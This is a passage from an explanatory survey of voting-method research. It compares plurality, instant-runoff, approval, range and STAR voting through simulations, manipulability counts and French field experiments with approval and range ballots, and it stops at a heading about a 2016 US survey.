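In Quinn's simulations, sincere plurality voting elects the Condorcet winner only in the easy elections. In the rest, about half the total, it elects someone else or there is no Condorcet winner. Only 11% of the contests in Miller's data from English constituencies had a plurality winner who was not the Condorcet winner. Those contests mostly had three serious parties, and many voters and candidates had already adapted to plurality voting. Quinn's elections are a much harder test, and the average gap between rules is probably larger in such a simulation than in a typical British seat.

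Some results surprised readers when Quinn (2017) shared figures for five rules on a discussion list in *Simplified VSE graph*. One reader asked whether plurality really did substantially better than instant-runoff voting if everyone was strategic. Another objected that approval voting did very well with strategic voters but far worse with sincere ones.

A sincere approval vote is hard to define, so Quinn tried two versions. In one, voters approved every candidate they considered above average, which was not the best approach for these electorates. In the other, 60% of sincere voters approved only their favourite.

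### How much voters gain from strategy

Wolk and colleagues extended Quinn's model and used it to compare seven rules in 10,000 simulated electorates with six candidates each. The simulated voters see a poll that reflects real support, with a typical error of 5 percentage points. They use it to estimate each candidate's chance of winning, and from that the average utility they can expect from the election.

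Suppose a Green supporter assigns utilities of 10 to Green, 7 to Left and 0 to Right, and estimates their chances of winning at 2%, 50% and 48%. The expected utility is 0.02 × 10 + 0.50 × 7 + 0.48 × 0 = 3.7. Under approval voting, this voter approves Green and Left, because both are worth more than 3.7. Under plurality voting, the voter multiplies each candidate's chance by the difference between that candidate's utility and 3.7. The results are 0.13 for Green, 1.65 for Left and −1.78 for Right, so the voter chooses Left, which has the highest value.

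STAR voting and a Condorcet method had the highest efficiency. Plurality and approval voting both elected better winners when voters took the poll into account than when they ignored it. In Smith's study, by contrast, every system did better with honest voters, according to the William Poundstone book excerpt that accompanies *Bayesian Regrets shown graphically*. Much of the difference comes from the polls, because following a poll helps plurality voters elect a good winner only if the poll contains information about who is popular.

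Wolk and colleagues also measured how much voters gain from a strategy. They took a group of voters who might use it and switched their ballots to it one at a time, starting with the voter who stood to gain most, until the winner changed. They then divided the last voter's gain or loss by the difference between that voter's utility for their favourite and for an average candidate. If the winner never changed, the result was zero.

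The Green supporter's average utility is 5.7, so the gap is about 4.3. If a strategy changed the winner from Right to Left, this voter would gain 7, or about 160% of the gap. A strategy that did this in one election out of ten and changed nothing in the others would score 16%.

By this measure, favourite betrayal scores 14% under plurality voting and 3% under instant-runoff voting. The strongest strategy under approval voting, which is to approve only the better frontrunner and everyone the voter likes more, scores 10%. The strongest strategy under STAR voting scores 2%. These scores include only the gain beyond the better of two simpler approaches, voting sincerely or responding to the poll in the ordinary way, so they don't measure the full reward for abandoning a hopeless favourite under plurality voting.

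Approval voters can thus gain nearly as much from this kind of extra calculation as plurality voters can, although they never need to abandon their favourite to do so. Oddly, favourite betrayal scores 9.8% under approval voting too, a gain that must come from the rest of the ballot.

Range voting was not among the seven rules in the study. Strategic range voters in a large election would cast approval ballots, so the approval results are a rough guide to how range voting would perform with strategic voters, but not with voters who use the whole scale.

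The people who built these models also campaign for particular rules. Smith co-founded RangeVoting.org. Wolk is executive director of the Equal Vote Coalition, which promotes STAR voting, and the paper declares this. The Equal Vote Coalition's *Election Accuracy* says that Quinn was vice chair of the Center for Election Science when the 2017 study came out and joined the coalition's board in 2020. Wolk and colleagues say that the early model came before the campaign for STAR, and that Quinn had expected it to favour rules based on medians. They tested other voter models and between three and 12 candidates, found broadly similar results, and published their code. Other researchers can therefore check the calculations, but the results still depend on which strategy the modellers choose for voters under each rule, and small changes in that choice can alter them substantially.

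### When strategic voting helps plurality

The fullest account of how strategic voting can improve plurality's winners comes from outside the campaigns, in Lehtinen's *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (2008). He simulated elections with three candidates and 2,001 voters and counted how often each rule elected the candidate with the highest total utility. This is a stricter test than regret, because a winner who is almost as good as the best counts as a complete failure.

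In Lehtinen's simulations, each voter gets a slightly inaccurate impression of every candidate's support, estimates the chances of a tie, and casts the ballot with the highest expected value. With these strategic voters, plurality and approval voting both elected the best candidate more often than plurality voting did with sincere voters. Approval voting had the highest rate, often close to 100%.

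Lehtinen's explanation is that strategic votes carry information about strength of preference. A voter who thinks their favourite is losing will readily switch to a second choice they like a lot, but has less reason to switch to one they barely prefer to their last choice. A candidate many voters see as a good second choice therefore gains more strategic votes than they lose.

The effect was clear under approval voting. In one set of elections, about 87% of voters with a well-liked second choice (X) approved two candidates, compared with 50% of those whose second choice was in between (Z) and 12% of those with a disliked second choice (Y).

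Plurality voting benefited less at first. Lehtinen's voters knew only how many first choices each candidate had, and some of them abandoned a favourite who seemed to have no chance and voted for a candidate they liked hardly more than the worst. Lehtinen thought this unrealistic, so he let voters switch only to a candidate they placed at least a fifth of the way up from their worst to their best. He also gave them some idea of how strongly other people felt. With both changes, plurality voting did almost as well as approval voting, but with the first alone it remained clearly worse.

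Lehtinen's simulated elections were unusually close. Every order of preference was equally likely, so each candidate had about a third of the first choices and voters disagreed about who had no chance of winning. Strategic voters could therefore switch to any candidate, including a good compromise. In an election with two clear frontrunners, a well-liked third candidate would lose strategic votes and gain hardly any. Lehtinen's simulations therefore probably overstate how well plurality voting performs, while Smith's understate it because they choose the frontrunners arbitrarily.

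Even so, Lehtinen also found that approval voting elects better winners than plurality. The two studies differ mainly in the size of the gap when voters are strategic. It is very large in Smith's study and close to zero in the most favourable version of Lehtinen's.

### Other models

More recent work has not settled the size of the gap, partly because much of it assumes sincere voters. *Electoral Systems Simulator* (2026) places voters on an economic scale and a social scale, and has each vote for the nearest candidate. It describes its results as a best case for every system. Mathematica's *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* found that plurality and instant-runoff voting did worse than Condorcet methods on every measure it used, but it also left out strategic behaviour by voters and candidates.

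*A Satisficing Voter Model*, a simulator on a personal website, allows for voters who are unsure of their own preferences. It includes range voting and can apply strategies adapted from Quinn's model. When every voter is strategic, range, approval, STAR and Condorcet methods all seem to elect nearly the best candidate. According to the site, its version of the strategies may contain mistakes. If the result holds, the choice among these rules matters much less than in Smith's tables, at least when polls are informative.

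Which rule performs best can also depend on how the model generates utilities. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, studied rules that award points by rank, such as plurality voting, which gives 1 point for first place and none for the rest. They proved that in very large elections, some rule of this kind does at least as well on average as any other rule based on rankings, if the model treats all candidates alike. The best set of points depends on how the utilities are distributed and on whether the aim is the highest total utility or a fairer spread among voters. In highly structured electorates, the best points did not resemble those of any familiar rule.

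Borda's points system shows this sensitivity in Smith's tables. With random utilities, 20 sincere voters and five candidates, it comes second to range voting, with an efficiency of 91%. But *Why range voting is "uniquely best" among all common proposals* says that Borda's system ranks far lower in many of Smith's other settings. To avoid inventing preferences, some researchers have run similar comparisons on Germans' survey ratings of politicians.

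### What the simulations leave out

All these studies put the same candidates on the ballot under every rule. In real plurality elections, parties hold primaries and press weaker candidates to withdraw, so a race with six serious candidates and no such efforts would be unusual. The simulations leave these efforts out, which makes plurality voting look worse than it often is.

The same assumption can also make plurality look better than it is. Regret compares the winner only with the other candidates who ran. If a good candidate stays out for fear of being a spoiler, regret does not include that loss, even though voters would have been better off with that candidate in office.

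The voting rule may also affect how candidates campaign. Ogren slightly raised or lowered some voters' opinion of a candidate and checked whether the candidate then won or lost. With five candidates and sincere voters, candidates under plurality voting had almost no reason to appeal to voters who strongly disliked them, because those voters would never rank them first. Under approval voting, the voters most worth persuading were those with a middling opinion of the candidate, so candidates had more reason to appeal beyond their base. Ogren did not test range voting.

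A simulated voter's utility is also only a guess at how well the winner will serve that voter. The Center for Election Science distinguishes voters' satisfaction on election day from the benefit they eventually get from the winner's time in office, and its simulations can measure only election-day satisfaction. They also ignore how hard each ballot is to fill in.

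## How often could voters manipulate each rule?

Gibbard's theorem does not show how often voters can gain from strategy. Researchers usually measure this by counting manipulable elections, those in which some group of voters could get a result they all prefer by voting insincerely.

### The test

The test starts with everyone's sincere ballots and the candidate they elect. For each losing candidate, the researcher finds all the voters who prefer that candidate to the winner and checks whether they could elect the candidate by changing their ballots while everyone else still votes sincerely. The election is manipulable if they could do so for at least one loser.

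Under plurality voting, a group trying to change the winner does best by all voting for the same losing candidate. Ties aside, this succeeds exactly when more people prefer that candidate to the winner than voted for the winner, so a winner with a majority is always safe. Under range voting, the group gives its candidate a 10 and every other candidate a 0.

In the example with Right, Left and Green, voters could manipulate the election under both rules. Left's and Green's supporters could elect Left under plurality voting, and Right's supporters could elect Right under range voting. Instant-runoff voting elects Left, and nobody can change that. To eliminate Left in the first round, Right's supporters would have to raise Green's first places above Left's 48, but Right would then have the fewest and be eliminated instead.

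### Eight rules compared

Green-Armytage applied the test to eight rules, using three kinds of electorate. In the first, a spatial model, voters and candidates have random positions on one or more issues. In the second, each voter has random utilities. The third comes from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people rate politicians from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage formed all 931 possible contests between three politicians rated in the same presidential election year, from 1968 to 2008. He treated the respondents as voters, normalised their ratings for range voting, and assumed that sincere approval voters approve everyone they rate above their own average.

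The table shows the share of these survey contests that voters could manipulate. The compromising and burying columns cover only three-candidate contests. In the compromising column, the group may only raise its own candidate, and in the burying column, it may only lower the winner.

| Rule | Any strategy, 3 candidates | Compromising | Burying | Any strategy, 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coombs (drops the candidate with the most last places) | 65.7% | 0% | 64.7% | 98.5% |
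| Range | 58.7% | 21.6% | 44.8% | 92.8% |
| Approval | 57.8% | 21.9% | 49.5% | 88.2% |
| Borda | 55.3% | 20.2% | 29.7% | 92.1% |
| Plurality | 28.9% | 29.1% | 0% | 69.6% |
| Minimax (a Condorcet method) | 28.0% | 0.8% | 20.9% | 56.8% |
| Instant-runoff | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0% | 22.1% |
| Two-round runoff | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 27.6% |

With three candidates, voters can manipulate range voting about twice as often as plurality voting. The ratio is similar in the spatial model. With four issues, three candidates and 99 voters, they can manipulate range voting 46.9% of the time, plurality voting 21.2% and instant-runoff voting 3.1%.

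Random utilities produce much higher figures. With 999 voters and three candidates, voters could manipulate every range, approval and plurality election, but only 16.6% of instant-runoff elections. Random utilities make elections unrealistically close, so the plurality winner has about a third of the votes, while about half the voters prefer any given rival to the winner.

### Raising one candidate or lowering another

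Plurality voters can only compromise, because a ballot with one mark gives them no way to lower the winner further. (The two plurality figures in the table should therefore be equal. Green-Armytage doesn't explain the small difference.)

Compromising helps voters less often under range voting than under plurality voting. A range voter's second choice already has a sincere score, so the voter has fewer points left to add than a plurality voter, whose second choice gets nothing until the voter switches. But those middling scores also make burying possible. A range winner often depends on points from people who prefer another candidate, as Left depended on the 196 points from Right's supporters, and those people can withhold their points.

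Under plurality voting, it is mainly supporters of weak candidates who are tempted to vote strategically, and Green-Armytage thinks this helps to explain why two parties dominate. Burying also tempts supporters of strong candidates. Its long-term effects are harder to predict, since plurality voting and the common runoff systems don't reward it. He warns that a rule with frequent burying would lead into "somewhat unknown territory".

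Green-Armytage also checked how complicated the strategies have to be. In the simplest one, everyone in the group gives their candidate the best possible score or rank and the current winner the worst. This worked in essentially every manipulable contest built from the survey under range, approval and plurality voting, but in only 60% of them under instant-runoff voting. The rest may need some of the group to vote for a weak candidate whom their own candidate could beat in the last round, which is hard to organise and can easily go wrong.

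### Candidates who gain by withdrawing

Candidates can also try to change the result. Green-Armytage gave the candidates in his spatial model preferences, so that each losing candidate would prefer a winner with similar views. He then checked whether any loser could get a winner they preferred by withdrawing, assuming everybody votes sincerely.

| Candidates running | Plurality | Instant-runoff | Minimax |
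|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 49.0% | 19.3% | 1.0% |
| 35 | 65.4% | 64.0% | 2.2% |

Plurality voting has the highest figure whatever the number of candidates, but candidates who would lose a plurality race rarely gain by entering it. With two candidates running and 35 others ready to join, only 3.0% of plurality elections allowed one of the 35 to get a winner they preferred by entering and losing, compared with 13.9% of elections under Borda's points system.

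Green-Armytage left range and approval voting out of this test because he assumed that voters rate the candidates against everyone who might have run, in which case a withdrawal cannot change the winner. His summary table rates both rules' vulnerability as "minimal" on the same assumption. His test of strategic voting instead assumes that range voters stretch their scores to fit the candidates on the ballot.

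### Contests built from German ratings

A rule that resists strategy may still elect poor winners. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman therefore scored 54 rules on both counts in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015). Their main source was the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly survey in which Germans rate politicians. From 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008, they formed 126,637 three-candidate contests. They treated the ratings as utilities and recorded how often sincere votes elected the candidate with the highest total.

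| Rule | Elects the candidate with the highest total | Resists manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Range, ratings as given | 100% | 18.1% |
| Range, normalised ratings | 95.5% | 70.3% |
| Approval | 95.4% | 71.9% |
| Borda | 95.4% | 62.3% |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise instant-runoff | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Instant-runoff | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Plurality | 90.3% | 77.5% |
| One ballot drawn at random | 51.8% | 100% |

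Plurality voting failed to elect the best candidate in 9.7% of contests, compared with 4.5% for normalised range voting. But voters could manipulate plurality voting somewhat less often.

The gap in resistance is much smaller than in the earlier American figures. This may be partly because the American count dropped respondents who gave two of the politicians the same rating, while the German one kept them. Someone who rates two politicians equally gains nothing by helping one beat the other, so keeping such people leaves fewer potential manipulators. The order of the rules hardly depends on the country. When Green-Armytage and his colleagues repeated the exercise with American ratings, the two sets of resistance scores had a correlation of 0.99.

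Range voting with unadjusted ratings scores 100% in the first column by construction, because the rule and the measure add up the same numbers. Its resistance is only 18.1%, probably because many people use a small part of the scale, which leaves them room to exaggerate. Suppose 60 voters rate A, B and C at 7, 3 and 2 out of 10, and 40 rate them at 3, 7 and 2. A wins by 540 points to B's 460. If the 40 give B a 10 and the others a 0, B wins by 580 to 420. With normalised ratings, the 60 would already give A a 10, B a 2 and C a 0. The 40 could then raise B only to 520 points, and A would still have 600.

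Green-Armytage and colleagues recommend the rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant-runoff winner otherwise. They also tested normalised range voting with the same condition, so that scores decide only when there is no Condorcet winner. This raised range voting's resistance to manipulation from 70.3% to 81.1% and lowered its success in finding the best candidate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Unlike ordinary range voting, the combined rule beats plurality voting on both measures.

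They prove that for most rules, including range voting, this condition never makes an election manipulable if it wasn't already. Under range voting, a majority can always elect whoever it likes by bullet voting. So if nobody can manipulate the election, no majority prefers another candidate to the winner. The voters who do prefer another candidate already rank that candidate above the winner, so changing their ballots can't make that candidate a Condorcet winner.

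### Why instant-runoff voting is hard to manipulate

Suppose A has 40 first choices, B has 35 and C has 25. C's supporters prefer A to B by 15 to 10, and B's supporters all prefer A to C. Under plurality voting, the 45 people who prefer B to A can elect B by voting together, because A has only 40 votes. Under instant-runoff voting, they can't stop A from winning. A candidate with more than a third of the first choices can't come last of three, and A's 40 supporters have no reason to rank anyone else first. A therefore reaches the final round and beats B by 55 to 45.

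Green-Armytage proved this for any Condorcet winner who is the first choice of more than a third of the voters. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, extends the idea to candidates who have more than an average share of first places in every possible round, such as more than a fifth in a round with five candidates. Such candidates are common in real data and account for most of the rule's resistance to manipulation.

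Durand uses a very simple model of the electorate. Each voter has a common ranking of the m candidates with probability θ and a completely random ranking otherwise. In a large electorate, the candidate at the top of the common ranking gets a share of the plurality vote close to θ + (1 − θ)/m. Half of the voters with random rankings prefer any given rival, a share of (1 − θ)/2. The election is manipulable if the second share is larger, which means that

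θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

With three candidates, voters can almost always manipulate plurality voting if fewer than one in seven of them share the common ranking, and almost never if more do. With ten candidates, the threshold is about 29%. For instant-runoff voting the threshold is zero, so in a large enough electorate even a very slight common preference makes manipulation almost always impossible.

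*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) calculates thresholds for the other standard ranked rules and compares them with film ratings from Netflix and ballots from 162 elections collected by FairVote. The political elections were much harder to manipulate than the film contests, but the order of the rules from most to least manipulable was nearly the same in both and mostly matched the model's predictions. Instant-runoff voting was manipulable in fewer than 12% of the film contests, whatever the number of candidates.

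The 2026 study doesn't cover range, approval or STAR voting, and Durand suggests a model suited to range voting as future work. A rough calculation is possible for three candidates if everyone scores their first choice 10, their second 5 and their last 0. Suppose 24 of 120 voters share the ranking A, B, C and the other 96 divide evenly among all six possible rankings. A has 56 first choices and only 48 voters prefer B to A, so those 48 can't elect B under plurality voting. Under range voting, A leads B by 720 to 600, but B wins by 680 to 640 if the same 48 give B 10 and the other candidates 0. With these scores, the first group must exceed one in four of all voters to prevent manipulation under range voting, compared with one in seven under plurality voting.

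Instant-runoff voting has less of an advantage when opinions run along a single line from left to right. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014), which compares 22 voting systems, finds that its lead seems to disappear in such electorates. In Green-Armytage's spatial model with one issue and three candidates, instant-runoff voting was manipulable in 17.1% of elections, compared with 15.3% for minimax, 28.2% for plurality voting and 59.4% for range voting. Instant-runoff voting can eliminate a centrist with few first choices early, much as it did Andy Montroll in Burlington, and a majority could then have gained by ranking the centrist first.

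### What the counts leave out

An election is manipulable if a successful strategy exists, whether or not anyone would find it. Smith objected to this approach in a review of a 2006 book by Nicolaus Tideman, who later worked on the study of German ratings. Tideman had scored each rule's resistance to strategy from 0 to 10, giving plurality voting 6.3, range voting 4.0 and approval voting 3.9. Smith thought this order was backwards. He pointed out that voters act largely independently and have to fill in their ballots before they know how others voted.

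Tideman agreed that his figures were flawed, but for a different reason. Most of the 87 elections he had used filled several seats, under a ranked method that makes strategic voting difficult. The later studies used ratings of politicians instead, and plurality voting still resisted manipulation more often than range voting.

The need for coordination, which Durand also acknowledges as a possible objection, protects some rules more than others. A complicated plan under instant-runoff voting might well fail in practice, whereas under range voting a party could print the instruction "Give everyone else a 0" on a leaflet.

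Smith's objection about counter-moves is harder to answer. In the example with 40, 35 and 25 first choices, B can win the plurality election only if C's other 15 supporters do nothing. If they switch to A, A wins by 55 to 45. Likewise, in the range voting example with Right and Left, Left wins again if Left's supporters exaggerate as much as Right's. Green-Armytage notes that whenever there is a Condorcet winner, plurality, approval and range voting all have at least one set of ballots that no group can profitably change. In one such set, everyone gives full support to the Condorcet winner and none to anybody else. He calls these ballots "rather artificial", but they show that an election can have a stable result even when a group could gain by changing its sincere ballots.

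The counts also miss a lot of strategic voting under plurality rule. An election counts as safe if no group could change the winner of a sincere vote by voting differently, however many people actually abandon their favourite. Smith, citing survey data, says that more than 90% of those who favoured Nader or Buchanan in 2000 voted for somebody else.

The counts also don't measure how much damage manipulation does. In the example with Right, Left and Green, manipulation under plurality voting replaces Right with Left, whose total score is 87 points higher, while manipulation under range voting replaces Left with Right. Each counts as one manipulable election for its rule. Measuring the damage wouldn't necessarily favour range voting, though. If sincere scores are close to true utilities, range voting usually elects the best candidate when voters are sincere, and replacing that candidate can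 only make the result worse. Plurality voting elects a worse candidate more often, so manipulation has more chances to improve the result.

Green-Armytage and colleagues list several possible refinements, such as weighting each strategy by the harm it could do, the number of voters it needs, the risk that it backfires or how easily others could block it. They chose the plain count because it is simple and widely used. They expect that, all else being equal, a rule with more opportunities for manipulation will be manipulated more. But other measures can reverse the order. When Wolk and colleagues measured how much voters gain from strategy, the strongest strategy gained them more under plurality than under approval voting.

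### Is an exaggerated score dishonest?

The test counts any departure from a sincere ballot as manipulation. It therefore treats a range voter who overstates a real preference by lowering a second choice from 4 to 0 the same as a Borda voter who reports a false preference by ranking a strong rival below a candidate they like even less.

In *Tideman Criticism of Range Voting*, a reply on RangeVoting.org, Lomax argues that only the second is insincere. No rule tells people how to spread their scores, so someone who cares a great deal about electing a favourite may reasonably give everybody else a 0. He writes that such a ballot is at most "melodramatic or exaggerated". Voters who give a second choice an 8 may see that candidate beat their favourite, but he thinks the score already shows that they wouldn't mind very much.

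The German figures support part of this argument. Defining a sincere ballot by normalised ratings instead of ratings as given raised range voting's resistance from 18.1% to 70.3%, with the same respondents and opinions. Counting any scores in the right order as sincere would presumably raise the figure further, but each voter would then have many sincere ballots, and the test would have no single result to start from.

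Tideman's objection to range voting still applies under a different definition of manipulation. In the email that Lomax answers, he says range voting works well if everyone is sincere and tolerably if everyone is strategic. He objects to "the pretense that people are supposed to vote sincerely" when those who understand the rule feel free not to. If informed voters use only the ends of the scale, he thinks the ballot should invite everyone to do so, as an approval ballot does.

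Lomax answers that voters should be free to decide how much of their influence to use. That is a fair reply for voters who know that a middling score weakens their vote, but not for those who think they are just following the instructions. The loss is also not always small, since Right's supporters gave Left a 4 and so lose 6 points out of 10 when Left wins.

Both sides of the debate agree that the main danger is one camp exaggerating while the other does not. Smith calls this one of range voting's main defects, but doubts that it would happen in a large election and expects the other camp to notice and adjust. Tideman also thinks both camps would probably use about the same amount of strategy. Neither offers evidence for this, and counting the elections that voters could manipulate can't provide it.

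## What happened when voters tried range and approval ballots in experiments?

Researchers have asked thousands of voters to try range and approval ballots on real candidates, and these experiments provide evidence of how people fill in a range ballot.

### A second vote on election day

Most of these experiments took place alongside French presidential elections. In the first round, each voter names one candidate, and the top two go to a runoff unless someone wins a majority. In 2002, with 16 candidates, the far-right politician Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly finished ahead of the Socialist Lionel Jospin and faced the sitting president, Jacques Chirac, in the runoff. *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting* (Baujard and Igersheim, 2010) describes how the shock fed a public debate about the voting method.

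Researchers ran experiments alongside every presidential election from 2002 to 2022. They wrote to everyone registered at a few polling stations, then set up their own booths and ballot boxes next to the official ones. After casting their official vote, people could choose to fill in an anonymous experimental ballot. The table covers the first four elections and uses approval averages collected by Igersheim and colleagues.

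| Election | Places | Candidates | Approvals per ballot | Range scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Gy-les-Nonains, Orsay | 16 | 3.15 | None |
| 2007 | Illkirch-Graffenstaden, Louvigny, Cigné | 12 | 2.23 | 0 to 2 |
| 2012 | Louvigny, Saint-Étienne, Strasbourg | 10 | 2.63 | −1 to 1, 0 to 2, 0 to 20 |
| 2017 | Four cities, including Strasbourg and Hérouville | 11 | 2.42 | −1 to 1, −1 to 2, 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 0 to 5 |

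The 2012 experiment is the most useful for comparing rules. Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2014) report in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* that 2,340 of the 4,319 people who voted at the five polling stations, or 54%, took part. Each participant filled in an approval ballot and one range ballot, with a different scale in each town.

The volunteers were not typical voters. Of the 1,294 who gave a usable answer about their official vote, 41.1% had voted for the Socialist François Hollande, who won only 33.2% at those polling stations and 28.6% in France. The researchers weighted these ballots to match the national result, which gave Hollande voters an average weight of about 0.7.

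Some of the weights were much larger. In Strasbourg, each voter for Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate in 2012, counted as 4.67 people, because they made up only about 4% of the participants whose official vote was known. Weighting corrects the mix of parties, but it can't correct for differences between the Le Pen voters who took part and those who didn't, who may well have been more hostile to the other candidates.

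### Who gained and who lost

The table shows the weighted results for the six leading candidates in 2012. The range columns come from *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017), which excludes the few ballots where a person's scores contradicted their approvals.

| Candidate | Official first round | Approvals | Average, −1 to 1 | Average, 0 to 2 | Average, 0 to 20 |
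|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Hollande (Socialist) | 28.6% | 49.4% | 0.14 | 0.94 | 9.45 |
| Nicolas Sarkozy (conservative) | 27.2% | 40.5% | −0.10 | 0.85 | 7.72 |
| Marine Le Pen (far right) | 17.9% | 27.4% | −0.34 | 0.67 | 4.94 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon (left) | 11.1% | 39.1% | 0.06 | 0.78 | 7.91 |
| François Bayrou (centre) | 9.1% | 39.2% | 0.11 | 0.91 | 7.94 |
| Eva Joly (Green) | 2.3% | 26.7% | −0.17 | 0.46 | 6.80 |

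Hollande came first with every type of ballot, and he also won the real election. The order below him changed a good deal. Bayrou moved from fifth place to second or third, and Le Pen fell from third to fifth, sixth or eighth, depending on the scale.

On the scale from 0 to 2, Bayrou and Le Pen got the top score from almost the same share of voters, 26% and 27%. They differed in the lower scores, which a plurality ballot doesn't record. Bayrou got a 1 from 39% of voters, while Le Pen got a 1 from only 13% and a 0 from 60%.

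Baujard and colleagues call candidates like Bayrou "inclusive" and candidates like Sarkozy and Le Pen "exclusive". Among people who voted for someone else, 33% approved of Bayrou, 31% of Mélenchon and 30% of Hollande, compared with 19% for Sarkozy and 12% for Le Pen. Supporters of Sarkozy and Le Pen also approved of fewer candidates than other candidates' supporters did. Similarly, in the 2002 experiment, Chirac and Jean-Marie Le Pen converted more of their approvals into official votes than other candidates did.

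The labels fairly describe who would benefit from a change of rule, but they partly restate the result, because a candidate whom many people like moderately will do well under any rule that counts moderate support. An "inclusive" candidate isn't necessarily a centrist, since Mélenchon stood well to the left of Hollande.

Range voting may have failed to pick the Condorcet winner in 2012. Baujard and colleagues think Bayrou would probably have beaten each rival head-to-head, yet Hollande led him on all three range scales and by ten points on the approval ballots. Hollande's lead on the scale from 0 to 2 was tiny and came from a town with fewer than 400 participants, so another sample could easily have reversed it.

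Strategic voting in the official election explains another part of the difference. In Strasbourg, where the scale was long enough to separate most candidates, 8.8% of participants had officially voted for a candidate they scored lower than another. After weighting, half of these votes went to Hollande. He gained from strategic votes under the official rule and from broad support under the experimental rules, which helps explain why he won under all of them.

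Desertion probably mattered more in 2017. Four candidates finished within five points of one another in the first round, led by Emmanuel Macron with 24.0%, while the Socialist Benoît Hamon won 6.4% after falling steadily in the polls. Baujard and Lebon (2020), in *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election*, studied 3,853 approval ballots from 13 polling stations and argue that the official result wrongly suggested that voters had rejected the old parties. Approvals in Hérouville fit that reading, since 52% of participants there approved of Hamon and 54% of Mélenchon, although Mélenchon won three times as many official votes nationally. These figures are unweighted and the participants clearly leaned left, but that matters less when comparing two left-wing candidates.

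All these comparisons are with the first round of a two-round election. Supporters of a trailing candidate have more reason to switch to another candidate under plurality voting, as the Brazilian mayoral elections showed, so the gap between official votes and approvals might be even wider under that system.

### How people scored

A purely strategic range voter uses only the two ends of the scale, but few participants did so in a 2017 experiment in Hérouville, France. Researchers gave participants a scale from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5 at random. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, found that 11.7% of ballots on the shorter scale and 4.5% on the longer one contained only the lowest and highest scores. A strategic voter might score minor candidates carelessly, but the shares were still low, at 18% and 8.7%,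 for the five major candidates alone.

Bullet votes were also much rarer on range ballots than on approval ballots. In 2012 a quarter of participants approved only one candidate. On range ballots, 6.5% gave one candidate the top score and all the others the bottom score when the scale ran from 0 to 2, compared with 3.9% on the scale from 0 to 20 and 2.2% on the scale from −1 to 1.

Many voters did not use the whole scale. In Hérouville, 84% used the full range when the scale ran from 0 to 3, but only 65% did when it ran from 0 to 5. On the scale from 0 to 20, which French schools use for marking, 2.9% of all scores were 20s. With ten candidates on the ballot, that is an average of about 0.3 per voter, so at least seven voters in ten gave nobody the maximum.

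Most simulations and counts of manipulable elections assume that sincere voters normalise their ratings, and a large minority here did not. Voters who don't normalise are less likely to change their scores when a new candidate enters, which helps range voting avoid spoilers. But they also give up influence. A voter in Hérouville whose highest score was 3 out of 5 had at most 60% of the effect of one who used both ends of the scale. Baujard and colleagues regard this unequal weight as a serious defect of long scales, because it depends on a voter's temperament rather than on how much they care about the result.

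The German ratings showed that range voting is much easier to manipulate when voters don't stretch their scores to the ends of the scale. Few of the French volunteers exaggerated their scores, but an organised party would have had plenty of room to do so.

Voters also contradicted themselves more often on a long scale. In Strasbourg in 2012, 8.9% of participants approved one candidate but gave a higher score to another whom they had not approved. In the other two towns, where voters had three scores to choose from, fewer than 4% did so. Most of the contradictions in Strasbourg were small, and about two-thirds of all scores there were round numbers (0, 5, 10, 15 or 20). Baujard and colleagues suggest that a scale with about nine steps would have suited most voters better.

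### Why −1 to 1 differs from 0 to 2

The French voters did not simply shift their scores up by 1 when the scale ran from 0 to 2 instead of from −1 to 1. Such a shift would make the two scales interchangeable, because adding 1 to every score leaves the order of the candidates the same.

In 2012 the average score across all candidates was 0.56 on the scale from 0 to 2 and 0.82 on the scale from −1 to 1, after adding 1 to the latter. Almost all the gain went to candidates whom people liked moderately or hardly knew. The least-known candidate, Jacques Cheminade, rose from 0.12 to 0.51. Le Pen stayed at about 0.67 and so dropped from fifth place to eighth, behind three minor candidates.

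The instructions explain part of this. A blank counted as 0, which is the bottom of one scale and the middle of the other, so candidates whom people skipped did better on the scale with negative numbers. Baujard and Igersheim foresaw this problem in 2007 and chose a scale from 0 to 2 for their experiment. Many people left the little-known Gérard Schivardi blank, and on a scale with negative numbers he would have scored higher than a well-known candidate whom voters disliked. The two researchers also worried that a president might win with a negative average. In 2012 Hollande averaged only 0.14, and just two other candidates averaged above zero.

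Blanks cannot fully explain the difference, because the share of voters giving Joly the top score also rose, from 8% to 20%. But the two scales were used in different towns, so in 2017 the researchers assigned the scales at random within the same polling stations in Strasbourg. They also counted a blank as the lowest score.

The effect shrank but did not disappear. On the three-step scales, again after adding 1, all six minor candidates scored significantly higher when the lowest score was −1. Cheminade rose from 0.14 to 0.37, while Marine Le Pen's change, from 0.15 to 0.18, could easily have been chance. Apparently, people who don't support an obscure candidate are willing to write 0 but reluctant to write −1, while those who reject a prominent candidate are willing to write −1.

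Even the leader changed, with Mélenchon ahead of Hamon by 1.22 to 1.09 on the scale from 0 to 2 and Hamon ahead by 1.28 to 1.21 on the other. With only about 250 ballots for each scale, the change may be due to chance, and Mélenchon led on both four-step scales. Still, an election authority that adopted range voting would have to choose the numbers and the treatment of blanks with some care, because both choices can affect the result.

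Adding more positive scores made much less difference. In Hérouville, candidates' average scores on the scales from 0 to 3 and from 0 to 5 were nearly the same after conversion to a common scale. Only a few little-known candidates gained from the longer scale, and they remained far behind.

### The 2016 survey in the United States

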